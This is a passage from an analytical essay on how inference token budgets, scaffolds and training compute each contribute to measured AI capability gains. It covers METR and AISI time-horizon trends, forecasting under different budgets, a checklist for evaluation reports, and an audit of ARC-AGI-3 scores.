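Training compute accounts for more than the whole rise, and the negative last row means that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute. This result depends on two uncertain numbers. One is the slope of 0.79, which comes from models of all sizes. If we use only the half of the major developers' models with the most training compute, the slope is only 0.47, and the contribution of compute falls to 1.7.

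The other uncertain number is GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post about training efficiency, estimated about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. With that figure and the original slope, compute contributes 1.9 log-odds. Changing the slope as well lowers the contribution to 1.1, less than half of the rise. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the estimates they considered least certain, and compute remained the largest factor at the frontier. This is stronger evidence that compute is the largest factor than that its share is 80% to 90%.

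The analysis also can't compare the contributions of training and inference, because Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for lack of data on their inference compute. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, as one would expect if longer reasoning produced some of the gain.

### Missing compute figures

Leading developers rarely publish training compute, so the data often lack the models that matter most for a forecast. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* combined compute estimates with benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the lowest training compute at which any model had reached each score. Across score levels, the median decline in required compute was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold. The declines at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

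The spread is partly due to the lack of a good compute estimate for o1. Grok 3 therefore counts as the first model at its level, although o1 reached that level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, later models look like a bigger improvement than they were. In the discussion below the post, a critic added that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost, because a reasoning model can reach the same score with less training and more inference. A reduction in training compute may then partly shift costs to the user.

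*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made direct estimates of the same kind and found yearly reductions in training compute of between 2- and 400-fold, with a median of about 10. It calls the method "quite unreliable", which is a fair judgement of both analyses. They are consistent with rapid efficiency gains, but a forecaster who chose one multiplier from this range could be wrong by a factor of 100 after one year.

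### Selecting the best models

Averaging only the highest scorers in each band can create a difference between bands that contain different numbers of models. Suppose scores within each band have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten best of 100 models will average about 17 points above their band's mean, while the ten best of 20 will average only about 8. The larger band would then appear nearly 10 points better, even if its typical model were no different. Ruiloba Portilla's curves average the ten best runs in each band, and the bands contain different numbers of runs.

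Different models also appear at different points along his curves. A curve may flatten at high token counts because the models with the longest answers weren't the strongest, and each of those models might still have improved with more tokens. His finding that returns diminish in every period is therefore weaker than the same finding from one model's capability curve. To measure how scores rise with tokens, he also removed runs that used more tokens than the best run but scored lower, which makes the slope look steeper and more consistently positive than it was.

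*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) solves the problem of unequal computation per token by counting operations instead, which is possible because all 19 of its models are open. Scores rose with inference compute and then flattened, at less than 10^16 operations on two easier mathematics tests and at much higher amounts on AIME and GPQA. But each point is again a different model, so where scores flatten depends on which models were available.

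### Floors and ceilings

All of these regressions need a scale on which progress looks steady, and log-odds provide one only if scores can range from 0% to 100%. Many tests have a lower ceiling because some of their official answers are wrong. If the real ceiling is 95%, a rise from 90% to 94% covers four of the five remaining points. That rise is a gain of 0.55 in ordinary log-odds, but 1.65 in log-odds measured against the real ceiling. Recent, expensive models are most likely to be near the ceiling, so the benefit of spending more can look three times too small.

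Guessing also puts a floor under scores. On a test with four options per question, a score of 30% is only 7% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Mertens and colleagues correct for this, but Gundlach and colleagues describe using the reported scores, so their GPQA Diamond trend probably understates improvement among the weakest models. A simple check is to repeat the regression using only scores between about 40% and 85%, though this shrinks the sample.

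### Running each model at several settings

Public data become much more informative when they include several runs of the same model. The analyst can then give each model i its own starting level and estimate the effect of inference only from differences between its settings j:

ln(s_ij / (1 − s_ij)) = a_i + γ·log₁₀(tokens_ij) + error

Anything fixed about a model, such as its size, release date or training, goes into a_i and no longer distorts γ. Applying the same method to the four invented runs, with points in place of log-odds and cost in place of tokens, gives the correct 10 points per tenfold increase in cost instead of 15, and shows that the large model is 10 points better at equal cost. If newer models gain more from each token, the analyst can let γ vary between models, but this requires more settings per model.

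Gundlach and colleagues' data include Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning levels, but the regression treats each level as a separate model. Few other models in public databases have such runs, and existing runs often use different scaffolds or stop at different limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol and over the same broad range of budgets when tracking trends. With such data, outsiders could separate inference gains from training gains without knowing any model's training compute, although a_i would still combine the effects of pretraining and RL.

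Until more such runs are available, the 48% figure for GPQA Diamond is reasonable evidence that rising spending accompanied a large part of progress on that test up to November 2025. It shouldn't be used as the inference share of any one model's gain or of progress on other benchmarks.

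## Forecasting from results obtained at different budgets

Evaluations at several token budgets can help forecast capabilities, but the choice of budget changes both the height and the slope of the trend. A forecaster should therefore choose a budget rule, refit every past model under it, and fit the trend at more than one budget. The forecaster should then project pretraining, RL and inference, each only as far as its limit allows, combine the projections, and state how uncertain they are.

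### Choosing a budget rule

METR's note on capability metrics describes three common rules. An evaluator can give every model the same budget, raise the budget until the score levels off, or fix a score and measure the cost of reaching it. With equal budgets, any growth in scores comes from the models. If the budget is raised until each model's score levels off, it can grow from one generation to the next, so the trend includes some inference scaling. Fixing the score gives a trend in cost, which leaves out scores that no earlier model could reach.

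METR's time horizons roughly follow the plateau rule. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six runs per task, and METR then checks whether the model had enough tokens. AISI estimated its 4.7-month doubling time under a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens. METR's and AISI's trends also use different tasks and success rates, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the budget.

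If the inference budget changes partway through a series of results, a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Those models introduced more RL and longer reasoning at the same time. Refitting the trend with old and new models at the same budget shows how much of the acceleration remains without the extra inference.

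### The same models at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

In July 2026, AISI reported that its cyber time horizons lengthened when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. At the frontier, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

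A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings. If a forecaster assumed AISI's earlier doubling time and didn't notice that the budget had changed, the rise would look like

log₂ 7 × 4.7 months = 13 months of progress

Smaller changes in budget matter too. Between these two budgets, the horizon grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.65, so each doubling of the budget looks like three months of progress. An evaluator who doubled the budget every year would find a horizon doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 4.7, even though the models were improving no faster.

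The rise is only sevenfold, although by AISI's estimate of how token requirements grow with human working time, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long. Models must therefore be failing many of the longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

### Runs that reach the cap

METR and AISI both find a horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the probability that a model completes a task of length h:

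P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ h))

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success probability equals 0.8, or 2^((a − ln 4)/b). The 50% horizon is always longer, by a factor that depends on the steepness b and is about four when b = 0.7.

AISI fits the curve to "token-censored" success rates. To estimate the horizon at 2.5 million tokens from longer runs, it counts any success that took more than 2.5 million tokens as a failure. The fit also penalizes extreme values of a and b. Without this penalty, the fit has no finite solution when a model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it.

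The penalty matters most near the top of the range. METR's note quotes an earlier AISI statement that without the 2.5-million-token cap, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". The 14-hour figure is therefore probably much less certain than the 2-hour one. METR corrected its own published horizons in March 2026 because of a mistake in a similar penalty.

Counting late successes as failures is correct when the question is what a model achieves within a budget. It goes wrong when the data include runs with smaller caps than the one of interest, as often happens with older models. Suppose a forecaster wants a model's success rate on one task at 50 million tokens and has ten runs:

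| Limit | Runs | Succeeded by 2.5 million | Succeeded later | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 5 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| 50 million tokens | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Treating the four unfinished short runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%. But nobody knows how those runs would have ended. Eight of the ten runs had not succeeded by 2.5 million tokens, and half of the four that continued succeeded later. A better estimate is

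1 − (8/10) × (2/4) = 60%

Refitting old models at a large budget without this correction makes them look too weak and makes later progress look too fast. The correction fails if the evaluator stopped the short runs because they were going badly. It also doesn't apply to runs in which the agent gave up, since a higher cap would not have changed those.

Censoring can also distort the trend at the small budget. If newer models plan further ahead when they expect a large budget, censored runs understate what these models could do with a real cap of 2.5 million, and part of the 60% difference in slope comes from censoring. Running a few recent models with the smaller cap, and telling them about it, would show how large this effect is.

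### Both trends one year ahead

A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 2.55 doublings a year. A trend 60% steeper gives 4.1, or one doubling every 2.9 months.

| Budget and trend | 80% horizon now | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens, doubling every 4.7 months | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 50 million tokens, doubling every 4.7 months | 14 hours | 82 hours |
| 50 million tokens, doubling every 2.9 months | 14 hours | 240 hours |

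The gap between results at the two budgets would grow from sevenfold to about twentyfold. For the same models, one forecast would be a day and a half of skilled work and the other six weeks.

These projections combine rates from different periods. The 4.7-month doubling time covers models since late 2024, while the 60% comparison covers only the past year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the older trend even at 2.5 million tokens, so the past year's growth at that budget may have been faster. If so, both the 12-hour and 240-hour projections are too low.

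If the two trends are extended backwards, the larger budget would have given a horizon only 2.4 times as long a year earlier. About 22 months earlier, the two horizons would have been equal, and before that the larger budget would have given the shorter one. A larger budget can't give a shorter horizon with censored runs, because it only adds successes. The difference in slope must therefore be fairly recent, which is a reason not to project it several years ahead.

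### What can continue

Another twentyfold increase would take the budget from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, which is technically possible. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not.

The cost grows quickly, however. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt with its 50-million-token limit, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,600. If spending grew in proportion to the limit, the same test would cost $71,000 at 1 billion tokens and $1.4 million at 20 billion. For ordinary users, chips are the tighter limit, since 20 times more tokens for every task would use up about two years of growth in capacity.

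Revenue determines how much developers can spend on that capacity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the revenue growth of frontier companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company's own growth accelerated. A forecaster who extrapolated the acceleration would soon predict faster growth than either company has achieved.

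Falling prices make an expensive result cheap later, though they don't raise the most that a model can do with a given number of tokens. If the cost of a given result falls threefold a year, then in about 2.7 years today's 50-million-token performance will cost what 2.5 million tokens cost now. Better models may deliver that performance at that price sooner. On the 4.7-month trend, a model limited to 2.5 million tokens reaches 14 hours in 13 months. A high-budget score is therefore a useful early indication of what ordinary users will have in one to three years.

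RL needs a separate projection. Suppose that one of the 2.55 yearly doublings at a fixed budget came from tenfold growth in RL compute. If RL compute could then grow only as fast as total training compute, fourfold a year, it would contribute about 0.6 doublings a year. The total would fall to 2.15 doublings a year, lengthening the doubling time from 4.7 to 5.6 months. Outsiders rarely know RL's contribution, so they should try several values.

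### Predicting expensive scores from cheap runs

High-budget tests are expensive, so a forecaster would like to test a model at low budgets and extrapolate its capability curve to higher ones. AISI is developing methods for this but still calls it an open question.

Forecasting across budgets is most promising for repeated attempts at tasks with checkable answers. METR's note cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that the share of problems solved at least once (pass@k, for k attempts) often rose smoothly over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Without an automatic check, methods for picking the right answer levelled off after several hundred attempts, so in such cases a pass@k forecast is a poor guide to the results users will get.

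The main difficulty is tasks that a model never solves in the low-budget runs. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could therefore be anything from zero to almost 100%.

Long tasks cause a similar problem for single attempts. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so runs at 1, 5 and 10 million would all have failed, with no sign that a larger budget could succeed. Extending a rising curve can instead overestimate performance at larger budgets, because the curve may be about to flatten.

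A forecaster can test an extrapolation method on existing data by hiding the results above 5 million tokens, predicting the score at 50 million, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. But older models are a poor guide to newer ones, which gain more from extra compute. On AISI's trends, the larger budget lengthened the frontier horizon about 2.4-fold a year ago. Applying that ratio to today's 2-hour horizon at the smaller budget gives a prediction of 5 hours at 50 million tokens, but the measured horizon is 14 hours. It is therefore safer to test at least one current model at the full budget and use the result to correct predictions for the others.

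### Combining the uncertainties

Errors in human working times affect the length of a time horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats those times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

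Increasing the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes the easier increase can overstate how fast later models will progress from hours to days.

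These errors can be combined in doublings. Suppose a forecaster expects 2.55 doublings from better models, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 0.65 from doubling the token budget, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Starting from 2 hours, the central forecast is 18 hours. If the errors are independent, the total standard deviation is

√(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67 doublings

This gives a range of about 12 to 29 hours, with roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the result. The range is for the number that the same evaluator will publish, in which errors in the human times mostly cancel out. A forecast of actual working time must also include the 2.3-fold uncertainty, or 1.2 doublings, which widens the range to 7 to 48 hours. Assuming independence also makes the range too narrow if, for example, faster research would both improve models and help them use more tokens.

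An evaluator or user chooses the budget, so averaging the 12-hour and 240-hour projections would produce a number that applies to neither budget. The forecaster should give a separate forecast for each budget and combine them only when predicting what people will spend.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how noisy the evidence can be. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on its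 own it was weak evidence that her January forecast was too low.

### METR's November 2026 reports

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizons with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months, or eightfold growth a year. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

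Work inside AI companies may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. At a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the delay may be growing. A forecast of economic effects therefore needs a separate trend for real work.

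METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

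METR guessed that AI help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the data on internal models rule that out. Halving the doubling time of a recent horizon trend because Anthropic's pace has doubled would count part of the acceleration twice, since the trend already includes models that benefited from faster research.

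### Forecasts built on compute alone

Many forecasts project training compute and assume that better methods add a constant amount each year. Suppose half of the old pace came from more compute and half from better methods, which is close to what Redwood Research's tentative guess implied. If the pace doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution of better methods has tripled. A forecast that holds it constant then predicts only half of the actual progress. If AI help explains 80% of the increase in pace, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so most of the forecast's error comes from leaving out that help.

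Compute still matters in such a forecast, but some of it now goes to inference for AI systems that do research, and their work improves later models at every budget. A compute forecast should therefore separate inference for research from inference for customers, because only research inference speeds up future training.

Whether this feedback can sustain itself is uncertain. Tadepalli modelled AI research with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, and distinguished the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of inference compute. For progress to keep accelerating, both measures, as the model defines them, must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimates were 3.45 doublings for the task share and 1.07 for research per unit of compute, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1. Acceleration sustained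 itself in 49% of his simulations. It did so in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to do training runs and experiments, which could slow the feedback. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. A forecaster can reflect this disagreement by giving some weight to a return to the old pace, some to the current pace and some to further acceleration, instead of extrapolating a single trend.

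### Does inference scaling lengthen or shorten timelines?

Ord's work supports longer timelines. If recent gains came mainly from using more tokens per task, each further gain makes every use of the model more expensive, and progress should slow once users will no longer pay for larger increases in token use.

Redwood Research's measurements support shorter timelines. On METR's tasks, progress was about as fast with a spending cap as without one, so there is little reason to expect progress to slow when spending reaches a limit. Spending can also still rise, since successful runs cost only about 3% of what a person would charge. Raising that to 100% would be a 33-fold increase. If AISI's exponent of 0.65 also held for METR's tasks, that increase would lengthen the time horizon almost tenfold, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Failed runs also cost money,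 so the actual room to increase spending is smaller.

Part of the disagreement is about which date to forecast. Inference scaling brings forward the date when an AI can first do a task at any price, but the task may not become cheap until much later. The earlier date matters more for AI research, because developers can afford large budgets for their own work. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. If research done with these budgets improves the next generation of models at ordinary budgets, it will also bring forward the date when the task becomes cheap.

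The trend at a fixed budget is the best test of the two positions. Ord's argument implies this trend should be much slower than the trend at growing budgets. AISI's results partly support him, because the trend was 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But horizons at the smaller budget still doubled every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that pace. On cyber tasks at least, a limit on tokens would have slowed progress considerably but not come close to stopping it.

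## What an evaluation report must state

A forecaster can refit a trend at a fixed budget only if evaluators publish the budget used for each score. The evaluator's logs already contain most of what a reader needs, such as how the runs ended and what they cost. The rest requires a few extra runs and one fact about training that only the developer knows.

### The checklist

| What to state | Reason |
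|---|---|
| Exact model version | Developers change models without changing their names |
| Effort setting | The same model can score very differently at another setting |
| Token cap and tokens used | The cap shows what the model was allowed, and usage shows what the score took |
| Share of runs that hit the cap | A large share means that a higher cap might raise the score |
| Number of attempts and how the answer was chosen | The best of ten attempts is a different measure from a single attempt |
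| Feedback | A model that learns its answer was wrong can keep searching |
| Scaffold and tools | Better context handling can look like a better model |
| Cost | Readers can judge who could afford the result |
| Scores at several budgets, each about ten times the last | One score can't show what more inference compute would add |
| Slope at the largest budget | It shows whether the score was still rising when the test ended |
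| The previous model, rerun under the same protocol | Old published scores often come from smaller budgets |
| A run with thinking off, with its token count | It helps separate training gains from longer reasoning |
| Whether the base model is new | If it isn't, new pretraining explains none of the gain |

One model name can refer to more than one version. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attack networks. The scores reported for an older model can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

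A report should state the cap on each attempt in tokens, because evaluators often publish limits in turns or minutes, which are hard to compare. When McFadyen and colleagues converted the usual limits for SWE-Bench Pro into tokens, the results ranged from 473,000 to 16 million. Some tests also have a second cap, such as the limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call that McFadyen and colleagues set separately from the total for the whole attempt.

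A report should state how many answers the model could submit in each attempt, and whether the score counts the first, the last or any correct one, because a single attempt can include many submissions. On FrontierMath, 90% of the gain from resubmitting came within three submissions. On TerminalBench, reaching 90% took 14 submissions without feedback and 5 with it.

The share of failed runs that hit the cap also limits how much a higher cap could raise the score. In the tests with feedback, a run ended as soon as the model gave a fully correct answer, so every run that used up its budget had failed. Even if all those runs had succeeded with more tokens, the scores could not have exceeded those in the last column.

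| Benchmark | Correct | Failed at the cap | Highest possible score with a larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 13.2% | 79.0% |

These limits apply only to the scaffold in the test. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, and a scaffold that prompted it to try new approaches might do better. A model told that it had a larger budget might also plan differently from the start.

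### What each control allows a reader to conclude

| What the report gives | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| One score with its token cap | The model can do at least this well, so the score is a lower bound |
| Share of failed runs that hit the cap | A higher cap could add at most this many points with the same scaffold |
| Scores at several budgets, and the slope at the largest | Ten times more tokens adds about this much, and the curve has or hasn't flattened |
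| The same model on two scaffolds | This many points depend on the scaffold |
| The previous model at the same budget | This many points came from changes to the model |
| Both models at the old and the new budget | This share of the jump came from training, and this share from extra inference |
| Thinking-off scores and token counts for both models | This much of the lead remains when the models reason less |
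| A statement that the base model is unchanged | The training gain came from post-training |
| The new base model before and after RL, at both budgets | This share of the training gain came from RL |

The first conclusion assumes that the model didn't find the answers in its training data or test environment. "Training" in the later rows includes better model design and better data, because a test of two finished models can't separate their effects from the effect of more training compute.

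Suppose a developer announces that a new model scores 50 and its predecessor 35. The new model had 10 million tokens per task and the old one had 1 million. The evaluator then adds scores for the new model at 1 million tokens and the old one at 10 million.

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 35 | 41 |
| New model | 42 | 50 |

The new model leads by 7 points at the small budget and 9 at the large one. Training therefore accounts for 7 to 9 of the 15 points (47% to 60%), and the larger budget accounts for the rest. If the new model scored 48 at 5 million tokens, its score was rising at the cap by 2/log₁₀ 2, or 6.6, points per tenfold increase in tokens, so its score of 50 is a lower bound. Without the two extra scores, a reader might credit all 15 points to training.

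### An audit of GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. But it scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, according to the organisation's figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

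The two setups use different scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them for the previous model. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also published scores and costs by effort setting.

| Effort setting of GPT-6 Astra | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
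|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapted one, come from different effort settings. At matched settings, the adapted scaffold adds between 36 points (at max effort) and 60 points (at medium). Going from medium to max effort adds 24 points with the standard scaffold but hardly changes the score with the adapted one. Higher effort also costs less, because the model finishes the games in fewer actions, so using the effort setting as a measure of inference compute would rank the costs in reverse order.

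Higher spending can't explain the gain from the adapted scaffold, which at high effort scored 45 points more for 54% less money. The model could still have processed more tokens, because OpenAI charged only a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. A full audit would need token counts as well as costs.

The costs are for whole test runs. TecStudio also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4 per task, but that figure is for a different test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and isn't the cost of the 100% score.

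The best scores of both models give a two-by-two comparison.

| | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gain from the adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gain from the newer model | 7.6 | 0.1 | |

A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score would see a jump of 37.3 points, but changes to the model account for only 0.1 to 7.6 of them. The gain with the adapted scaffold is 0.1 points, mainly because GPT-6 Astra already scored near the maximum with it. The 7.6-point gain in the standard score is therefore better evidence of progress between the two models, although some of it could come from a difference in effort settings.

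Constantin (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" means scaffold. The headline goes too far, because the model scored 62.7% without the adapted scaffold. ARC Prize would have to run that scaffold with a much weaker model to find out how much it can do on its own.

The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost 9 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing that 79% with Astra's 100% on the adapted setup would instead put Astra 21 points ahead. The standard setup is the fairer basis for comparing developers. The adapted score is more relevant to a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but then Fable 5.2 should also get a setup suited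 to it.

### What recent launches disclose

OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6.2 Astra gives relative costs alongside some scores, which is enough to attribute gains roughly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% on normal input and output and 60% on cached input.

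If the mix of tokens stayed the same, the price cuts alone would have lowered the cost to between 40% and 80% of its old level. The cost fell to less than a third, so the model must also have used at least 17% fewer tokens, and possibly less than half as many. The 5.2-point gain therefore came from changes to the model or its scaffold, not from extra tokens.

OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, at 5% of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same prices as OpenAI, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 must therefore have used roughly 20 times as many tokens, if its mix of token types and its cached prices were similar. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the two scores cover slightly different tasks.

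OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations used to judge whether the model had reached a risk level from those included for information. The distinction helps readers see which tests most need a large token budget, because a low score caused by a small cap could lead to weaker safeguards. The card also includes OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Mowshowitz shows in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The token budget used for each benchmark in such an index can affect the total.

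The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes training only in general terms. Its section on data and training says that OpenAI uses RL to teach its models to reason, but not whether Astra has a new base model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests new pretraining, but it doesn't state how much of the gain came from pretraining.

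The same card does report its jailbreak test results against a budget. An attacker gets n attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would stay safe through 100 of them only 37% of the time. OpenAI's other capability tests could use the same format, with tokens or attempts on the horizontal axis.

According to Anthropic's launch page, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An evaluator must therefore name the configuration, since Fable's safeguards could lower its score on a cyber test. The page also lists a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so costs and completion times are meaningful only if the evaluator states the mode. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card includes a METR report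 on the model's capabilities and Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

Corrections to earlier cards show why small details matter. Anthropic first wrote that Claude Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, but corrected this to high effort two days later in the model's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Readers can spot such mistakes only if the settings are public.

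For Google's Gemini 4, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reports effort settings and efficiency comparisons. In its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 at its top effort setting and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Fable 5.2. This ranking uses each model's highest setting, so it doesn't compare them at equal inference compute.

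Artificial Analysis also identifies the models with the best score for their cost, and no Google model is among them. For each Gemini 4 model, some other model did at least as well without costing more. The same is true when models are compared by output tokens instead of cost. These results help buyers, but they don't show how much of Gemini 4's improvement came from training. Measuring that would require testing Gemini 4 and its predecessor at the same budgets.

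In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested both models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated company network, and stated that it had switched off the cyber safeguards on all three. Testing them together avoids relying on old scores from a different protocol.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and other high-compute modes

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more inference compute than ordinary Gemini 3, without a separate model card. A second card might add little if the tests of ordinary Gemini 3 used as much compute as Deep Think does, but if they used much less, the existing card doesn't show what Deep Think can do.

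Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50 on a dangerous task. Its model scores 40 in the ordinary mode and gains 8 points with every tenfold increase in inference compute. A mode that uses 30 times as much compute would score about 52, so the same trained model would cross the threshold only in that mode.

Brown proposes updating preparedness frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use". These frameworks are company policies that link capability levels to safeguards. For Deep Think, this means Google should test Gemini 3 over the whole range of compute that users can realistically reach, whatever it calls each product.

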